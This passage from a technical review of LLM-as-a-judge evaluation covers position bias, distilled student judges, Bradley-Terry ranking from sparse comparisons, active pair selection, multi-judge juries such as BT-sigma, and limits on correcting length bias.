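The student beat the uncorrected teacher on every quality with about a thirtieth of its parameters, and its sensitivity was only 0.03 or 0.04. But the gain was very small on consistency and relevance, where the averaged teacher remained far better. On fluency, the student beat the averaged judgements it had learned from. About 2,000 training examples were enough for coherence.

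In another version, the student also receives one sampled answer from the teacher and learns to correct it. This raised the best accuracy on coherence to 66.7 per cent, but it also requires a call to the large model. It was more useful on multiple-choice reading questions, where four options have 24 possible orders, so full averaging takes 24 calls. On these questions, a student given the teacher's answer reached 68.1 per cent, close to the averaged teacher's 68.3, while most students without that answer stayed near chance.

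Averaging over both orders is easy when there are only two texts to compare, so the student model's main advantage is its smaller size. The student is also less general than a zero-shot judge. The researchers tested their students only on the kind of material they had trained them on, and a new task would need new unlabelled examples and new judgements from the teacher.

### Position bias in later judges

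Models newer than those of 2023 still show position bias. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judges on 22 tasks and collected over 150,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each chose the same winner in both orders 82 per cent of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku did so 57 per cent of the time. Chance variation does not explain the changes in verdict, because the most capable judges gave the same answer at least 95 per cent of the time when given an identical prompt again. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no preference for either position on MT-Bench but clearly favoured later answers on DevBench, a set of software development tasks.

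Consistency had little to do with the length of the texts and much more to do with the gap in quality between them. Judges were least consistent when the two systems were about equally good. This agrees with the prediction for close pairs, but part of the pattern comes from how Shi and colleagues measured the gap. They took the distance of a system's win rate from one half and counted every inconsistent verdict as half a win, so a gap of 0.4 is possible only if the judge was consistent on at least 80 per cent of the pairs.

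Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, provide evidence that avoids this problem, though it concerns hard questions, not close pairs specifically. They compared how often judges changed their verdicts after a swap on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. The median rate for 16 judges rose from 9 per cent on MT-Bench to 17 per cent on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 13 to 38 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were instead more consistent on JudgeBench.

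Norman and colleagues also measured position bias on MT-Bench as the distance between the first answer's share of wins and 0.50. Across 21 judges, this distance ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models were not always less biased. The distance was 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers had switched off the models' built-in reasoning, and turning it on might change these figures.

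The usual swap test also doesn't show whether a judge favours the first position or the label "A", because the first text normally has that label. In *CalibraEval*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) separate the two by swapping labels and positions independently. They then fit a curve that corrects the judge's probabilities so that its answers agree as closely as possible across the arrangements. The method needs no human ratings, and for ChatGPT a tenth of the data gave more than 85 per cent of the improvement from using all of it. The curve never reverses the order of two probabilities, so for a simple win or loss it again just moves the threshold.

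The correction helped weak judges most. On RewardBench, it raised ChatGPT's chance-corrected agreement with itself across arrangements from 20 to 32, where 100 is perfect. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 65.3 to 67.1 per cent. GPT-4o's self-agreement, averaged over three test sets, rose only from 78.1 to 78.5. Li and colleagues did not compare their method with plain averaging over both orders. When they added an instruction to avoid position bias, average self-agreement fell for five of the six judges.

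### Consistent judges can still be wrong

Swap tests measure whether a judge chooses the same text in either order, so a judge that always chose the longer text would pass every one. After averaging over the two orders, FlanT5-11B's answers on coherence no longer depended on order, but they still contradicted the human ratings for 31 per cent of pairs.

A judge can have less position bias than another and still agree less with people. Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench, GPT-5.4-mini had one of the smallest position biases, at 0.013, but the lowest chance-corrected agreement with human choices, at 0.38. DeepSeek V3.2 had the third-largest bias, at 0.094, and the third-highest agreement, at 0.49.

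## Statistical models: scores from fewer comparisons and from several judges

Comparing every pair in both orders takes a lot of computation, so Gales's group looked for ways to rank texts when the judge has compared only some of the pairs. The win ratio and the average probability can then be misleading, because some texts are compared with stronger texts than others are. Suppose a judge makes only three comparisons among four texts. It gives a probability of 0.60 that A is better than B, 0.60 that C is better than D, and 0.80 that A is better than D.

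| Text | Opponents | Win ratio | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, D | 2/2 | 0.70 |
| B | A | 0/1 | 0.40 |
| C | D | 1/1 | 0.60 |
| D | A, C | 0/2 | 0.30 |

B is probably better than C, although both measures put C higher. B lost only narrowly to A, which beat D easily, while C beat D only narrowly. A statistical model can rank B above C because it fits scores to all the texts at once and so takes into account the strength of each opponent.

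### The Bradley-Terry model

The most widely used model of this kind comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each text i a hidden score s_i, and the chance that i beats j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 0.50 probability of winning. A text that leads by 1 has a probability of about 0.73, and one that leads by 2 has about 0.88. A computer searches for the scores that make the observed wins and losses most probable. A text that won every comparison would get an infinite score, so Liusie and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on using fewer comparisons, added a small fraction of a win to each comparison.

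They also adapted the model to use the judge's probabilities. In this soft Bradley-Terry model, each comparison contributes the factor

P(i beats j)^p_ij × (1 − P(i beats j))^(1 − p_ij)

so a probability of 0.70 counts as 0.7 of a win and 0.3 of a loss.

The models help when some comparisons are missing. When one judge has compared every pair, Bradley-Terry gives the same ranking as the win ratio, and soft Bradley-Terry gives the same ranking as the average probability. This is because, at the best fit, each text's predicted wins add up to its actual wins, and a text with a higher score has more predicted wins against the same opponents.

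### Product of experts and least squares

Liusie and colleagues derive soft Bradley-Terry as one case of a product of experts. Each comparison is an "expert" that supplies a probability distribution over the difference between two scores, and multiplying the distributions gives the probability of a whole set of scores:

p(scores) ∝ product over all comparisons of p(s_i − s_j | p_ij)

Another choice of expert is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on p_ij − 0.5 and equally wide for every comparison. Multiplying bell curves amounts to adding up squared distances from their centres, so the most probable scores are the ones that minimise

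sum of (s_i − s_j − (p_ij − 0.5))²

This is ordinary least squares, which has an exact solution. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.70 against B, B 0.60 against C, and A 0.65 against C. Subtracting 0.5 gives gaps of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.15. These conflict, because the first two put A 0.30 above C and the direct comparison puts it only 0.15 above. Least squares spreads the disagreement of 0.15 equally over the three comparisons:

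| Pair | Gap from the judge | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| B over C | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A over C | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The fitted gaps are consistent, since 0.15 and 0.05 add up to 0.20. Soft Bradley-Terry gives gaps of about 0.63, 0.21 and 0.84 on its own scale, which correspond to almost the same probabilities (0.65, 0.55 and 0.70). In the earlier example with four texts, the three gaps don't conflict, and least squares places A, B, C and D at 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0, with B above C.

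### How many comparisons are enough?

For SummEval, Liusie and colleagues had each judge compare all 240 ordered pairs of summaries per article. They then drew 48 of the stored answers at random, repeated the draw 100 times, and averaged the Spearman correlation with human ratings over the four qualities.

| Judge | Win ratio, 48 | Bradley-Terry, 48 | Average probability, 48 | Soft Bradley-Terry, 48 | Soft Bradley-Terry, all 240 |
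|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-3B | 34.1 | 36.6 | 38.4 | 42.6 | 44.3 |
| FlanT5-11B | 31.2 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 38.5 | 40.5 |
| Llama2-7B | 21.6 | 23.4 | 24.0 | 26.8 | 28.4 |
| Llama2-13B | 30.8 | 33.1 | 33.7 | 37.7 | 39.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.7 | 31.9 | 31.1 | 33.2 | 37.7 |

With FlanT5-3B as the judge, leaving out four-fifths of the comparisons lowered performance by 9.5 points under the win ratio but only 1.7 under soft Bradley-Terry. Least squares did almost as well as soft Bradley-Terry, reaching 42.4. Mistral-7B lost 4.5 points even with soft Bradley-Terry, so how much performance drops with fewer comparisons depends on the judge.

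The saving is larger for large collections. On HANNA's 1,056 stories, soft Bradley-Terry's correlation had nearly levelled off after ten times as many comparisons as stories. Judging each pair in both orders brings that to about 21,000 calls, or 2 per cent of the full set. For coherence judged by Mistral-7B, the correlation was 38.6 with that many comparisons and 38.9 with five times as many. The researchers never ran the full set, so they inferred the final level from the flattening curve. Least squares sometimes did badly on this task when there were very few comparisons.

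*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* cites the 2024 result to support using a Bradley-Terry model to rank exam questions from a sparse set of comparisons.

### A bias term in place of the second call

Permutation averaging spends two calls on each pair. Liusie and colleagues instead put position bias into the model, so that every call can go to a new pair:

P(i beats j, with i first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j + b)))

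They set b to ln(m / (1 − m)), where m is the judge's average probability for the first text. Llama2-7B's average was 0.78, so b is about 1.27. For least squares, they subtract m instead of 0.5 from each probability. Like reweighting, the b term assumes that position shifts the log-odds equally in every pair.

On the HANNA stories, comparing each pair in a single order, with the bias term, did about as well as comparing pairs in both orders with the same total number of calls. Using a single order was often better with few calls, and using both was sometimes slightly better with more. Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, call the bias term "home advantage", as in sport, and estimate it together with the scores.

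### Choosing the next pair

A user can also make fewer calls by choosing which pairs to compare. In the 2024 paper, choosing pairs to reduce the overall uncertainty of the scores improved the soft methods by about half a point at 48 comparisons. Under the Gaussian model, the best choice doesn't depend on the judge's answers, so a user can plan all the comparisons in advance.

Fathullah and Gales choose each pair after seeing the earlier answers. They fit the model, approximate the distribution of the scores with a Gaussian, compare the most informative pair, and fit again. For a pair in which i currently ranks above j, their best measure is the probability of reordering, meaning the probability that j is really better:

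P(reordering) = Φ(−(estimated lead of i over j) / (standard deviation of that lead))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose one pair has a lead of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and another has a lead of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The probability of reordering is 16 per cent for the close pair and under 1 per cent for the other, so the close pair is compared next. The 2024 rule for soft Bradley-Terry would pick the other pair because its lead is more uncertain, even though another comparison is unlikely to change the order.

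The table shows how many comparisons FlanT5-3B needed to reach 90 per cent of its correlation with all 240.

| Rule for choosing pairs | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum uncertainty (2024) | 82.8 | 39.4 | 30.3 | 61.4 |
| Probability of reordering | 28.1 | 17.7 | 18.8 | 22.2 |

With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the number for coherence fell from 73.1 to 35.6. The older rule is a weak baseline, though. In the 2024 simulation, FlanT5-3B already reached 96 per cent of its full correlation, averaged over the four qualities, with 48 random comparisons. On the HANNA stories, the older rule did worse than random choice when it selected 100 or 400 pairs at a time. The SummEval figures don't include random choice, so they probably overstate how much choosing by reordering adds.

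Other groups have also found that comparing uncertain pairs helps. *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers* (2026) reports gains in ranking search results with a FlanT5 judge and a fixed number of calls. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), a rule that chose pairs by their entropy, a measure of uncertainty, recovered rankings best when noise was low to moderate.

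### Adding marks, and the problem of overconfidence

Because a product of experts can combine different kinds of evidence, Fathullah and Gales added absolute scores to the comparisons. The judge assigns probabilities to the ten possible marks for a text, and the mean and variance of that distribution define an additional bell curve for the text. With FlanT5-3B and all comparisons, this raised the average correlation on SummEval from 42.3 to 43.2 and required only 16 extra calls per article. Changing the shape of the comparison experts moved the average by at most 0.1, while replacing the judge with Qwen2.5-14B raised it to 52.0.

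The judges' probabilities were also overconfident. When Fathullah and Gales chose pairs by uncertainty, the correlation often peaked early and then fell as they added the remaining comparisons. Accuracy rose when they discarded the least confident answers, but dropped again among the most confident ones. The Qwen2.5 judges ranked texts better than FlanT5-3B but were more overconfident.

A standard remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the log-odds by one number. With a temperature of 2, a probability of 0.80 becomes 0.67. Temperature scaling reduced FlanT5-3B's average gap between confidence and accuracy on coherence from 9.8 to 1.0 percentage points. However, Fathullah and Gales show that it only rescales the fitted scores and leaves the ranking unchanged. Their proof assumes that the judge's probabilities fit the statistical model exactly, which real probabilities seldom do. They suggest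 averaging over several prompts or several judges instead.

### Cycles and juries

Sometimes a judge's choices form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No set of scores fits a cycle, and averaging over the two orders of each pair doesn't remove it. In *Who can we trust?*, a paper from Gales's group presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) use cycles as a sign of an unreliable judge. They calculate the fraction of all possible groups of three texts that form a cycle. For 16 summaries, there are 560 possible groups.

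For engagingness on TopicalChat, the average rate was 44 per cent. Cycles alone can't produce that figure, since six replies form 20 groups of three, and at most 8 of those (40 per cent) can be cycles. The measure probably also counted pairs whose winner changed when the two replies were swapped.

Their jury model, BT-sigma, combines several judges and gives each judge k its own parameter σ_k:

P_k(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j) / σ_k))

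If two texts' scores differ by 1, a judge with a σ_k of 0.5 should give the better text a probability of 0.88, and a judge with a σ_k of 2 should give it only 0.62. The model learns the scores and the σ_k values together from the judges' probabilities, without human labels. A judge whose probabilities are erratic, or barely related to the shared ranking, gets a large σ_k. When every judge has compared every pair, BT-sigma ranks the texts by the average of the judges' probabilities, weighted by 1/σ_k.

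Qian and colleagues tested a jury of eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

| Method | SummEval | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 45.15 | 54.64 |
| Bradley-Terry | 47.34 | 57.26 |
| Soft Bradley-Terry | 49.40 | 58.50 |
| BT-sigma | 50.50 | 59.92 |
| Best single judge, Gemma-2-9B | 50.40 | 63.66 |

Soft Bradley-Terry scores 4.25 points higher than average probability on SummEval, probably because it corrects position bias. Qian and colleagues averaged the two orders of each pair before fitting their Bradley-Terry models but describe no such step for average probability. The Bradley-Terry model itself can't explain the gain, because with a full set of comparisons the two methods should rank texts identically. The learned reliabilities account for the further 1.1 points.

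Gemma-2-9B alone did about as well as the whole jury on SummEval and better on TopicalChat, where its best result came from plain Bradley-Terry. A user without human ratings wouldn't know that Gemma was the best judge, though the σ_k values give a hint. On SummEval, the linear correlation between 1/σ_k and agreement with people was 0.72 across the eight judges.

At the same conference, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) presented nearly the same model in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, fitting it to wins, losses and ties. With ten judges ranking 20 chatbots, learning each judge's reliability raised the correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 97.0 to 99.6. In their simulations, a model that treated unequally reliable judges as equal gave confidence intervals that shrank around the wrong scores as comparisons accumulated.

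*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same contradictions within each comparison. Its judges may declare a tie. The usual practice of also recording a tie whenever the verdicts from the two orders differ creates another kind of contradiction, in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. For each outcome (win, tie or loss), TrustJudge adds the probabilities from both orders, then takes the most likely outcome.

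TrustJudge cut the share of five-answer groups containing a contradiction from 15.2 to 4.4 per cent with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, and from 24.3 to 6.0 per cent with GPT-4o. Agreement with human-checked verdicts rose much less, from 80.4 to 81.6 per cent for Llama and from 78.7 to 81.5 per cent for GPT-4o. Part of the gain in consistency may come from fewer ties. TrustJudge makes verdicts more consistent but doesn't produce a ranking, so a user could pass its results to a Bradley-Terry model to get one.

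### Token probabilities and shared biases

Most of these methods work best with the probabilities that a judge assigns to its possible answers, which many closed models don't provide. The main version of BT-sigma requires them. In the simulation with 48 comparisons, FlanT5-3B reached 42.6 with soft Bradley-Terry, which uses the probabilities, but only 36.6 with wins and losses alone. Qian and colleagues also tested a version of BT-sigma that uses only wins and losses, and it reached 60.15 on TopicalChat, slightly higher than the main version.

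Shared bias would remain even with better access to probabilities. If most of a jury consistently favours long answers, BT-sigma treats those judges as reliable, and the ranking keeps their bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) that the problem also affects models with an explicit term for length. If long answers score one point higher, that point could come from their quality or from the judge's preference for length. Both explanations predict every comparison equally well, so more comparisons wouldn't show which is right. Position bias can be separated from quality because the same text can be shown in either position.

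A user can get around this by assuming that length is unrelated to quality. On a test designed to make that assumption true, it raised the share of the five best answers found by Llama-3.1-8B's ranking from 50 to 82 per cent. On SummEval, where people tended to prefer longer summaries, it lowered the share of top summaries found from 52 to 43 per cent. Xu, Zeng and colleagues recommend checking the correction against a few trusted labels, or having the judge compare long and short versions of the same content.

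### From stored comparisons to live use

The reductions in the number of comparisons needed on SummEval come from simulations that use stored judgments. These simulations are good for comparing methods, because every method receives the same judgments and the researchers can repeat the sampling many times. They also show how close a ranking from a subset of comparisons comes to the same judge's ranking from all of them.

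A live judge may answer differently when asked the same question again, so tests on stored verdicts leave out this variation. In Xu, Zeng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini changed 8 per cent of its verdicts when sampled at a temperature of 1. Their rule for choosing which pairs to compare beat two standard rules on stored verdicts, but that lead disappeared when the simulated judge could vary its answers. This variation matters less for methods that use the judge's probabilities directly, since repeating a prompt should give nearly the same probabilities.

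Stored answers also arrive instantly. In live use, random pairs can all go to the judge at once, but choosing each pair by its probability of reordering requires waiting for the previous answer and refitting the model each time. Selecting pairs in batches reduces the delay.

Someone using the method in practice also can't tell when the ranking has reached 90 per cent of its final agreement with people, because that calculation needs both the full set of comparisons and human ratings. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* proposes using the spread of the estimated scores relative to their uncertainty instead, which requires neither. This measure rose along with accuracy in the paper's experiments, but a judge with a consistent bias could also produce well-separated scores.
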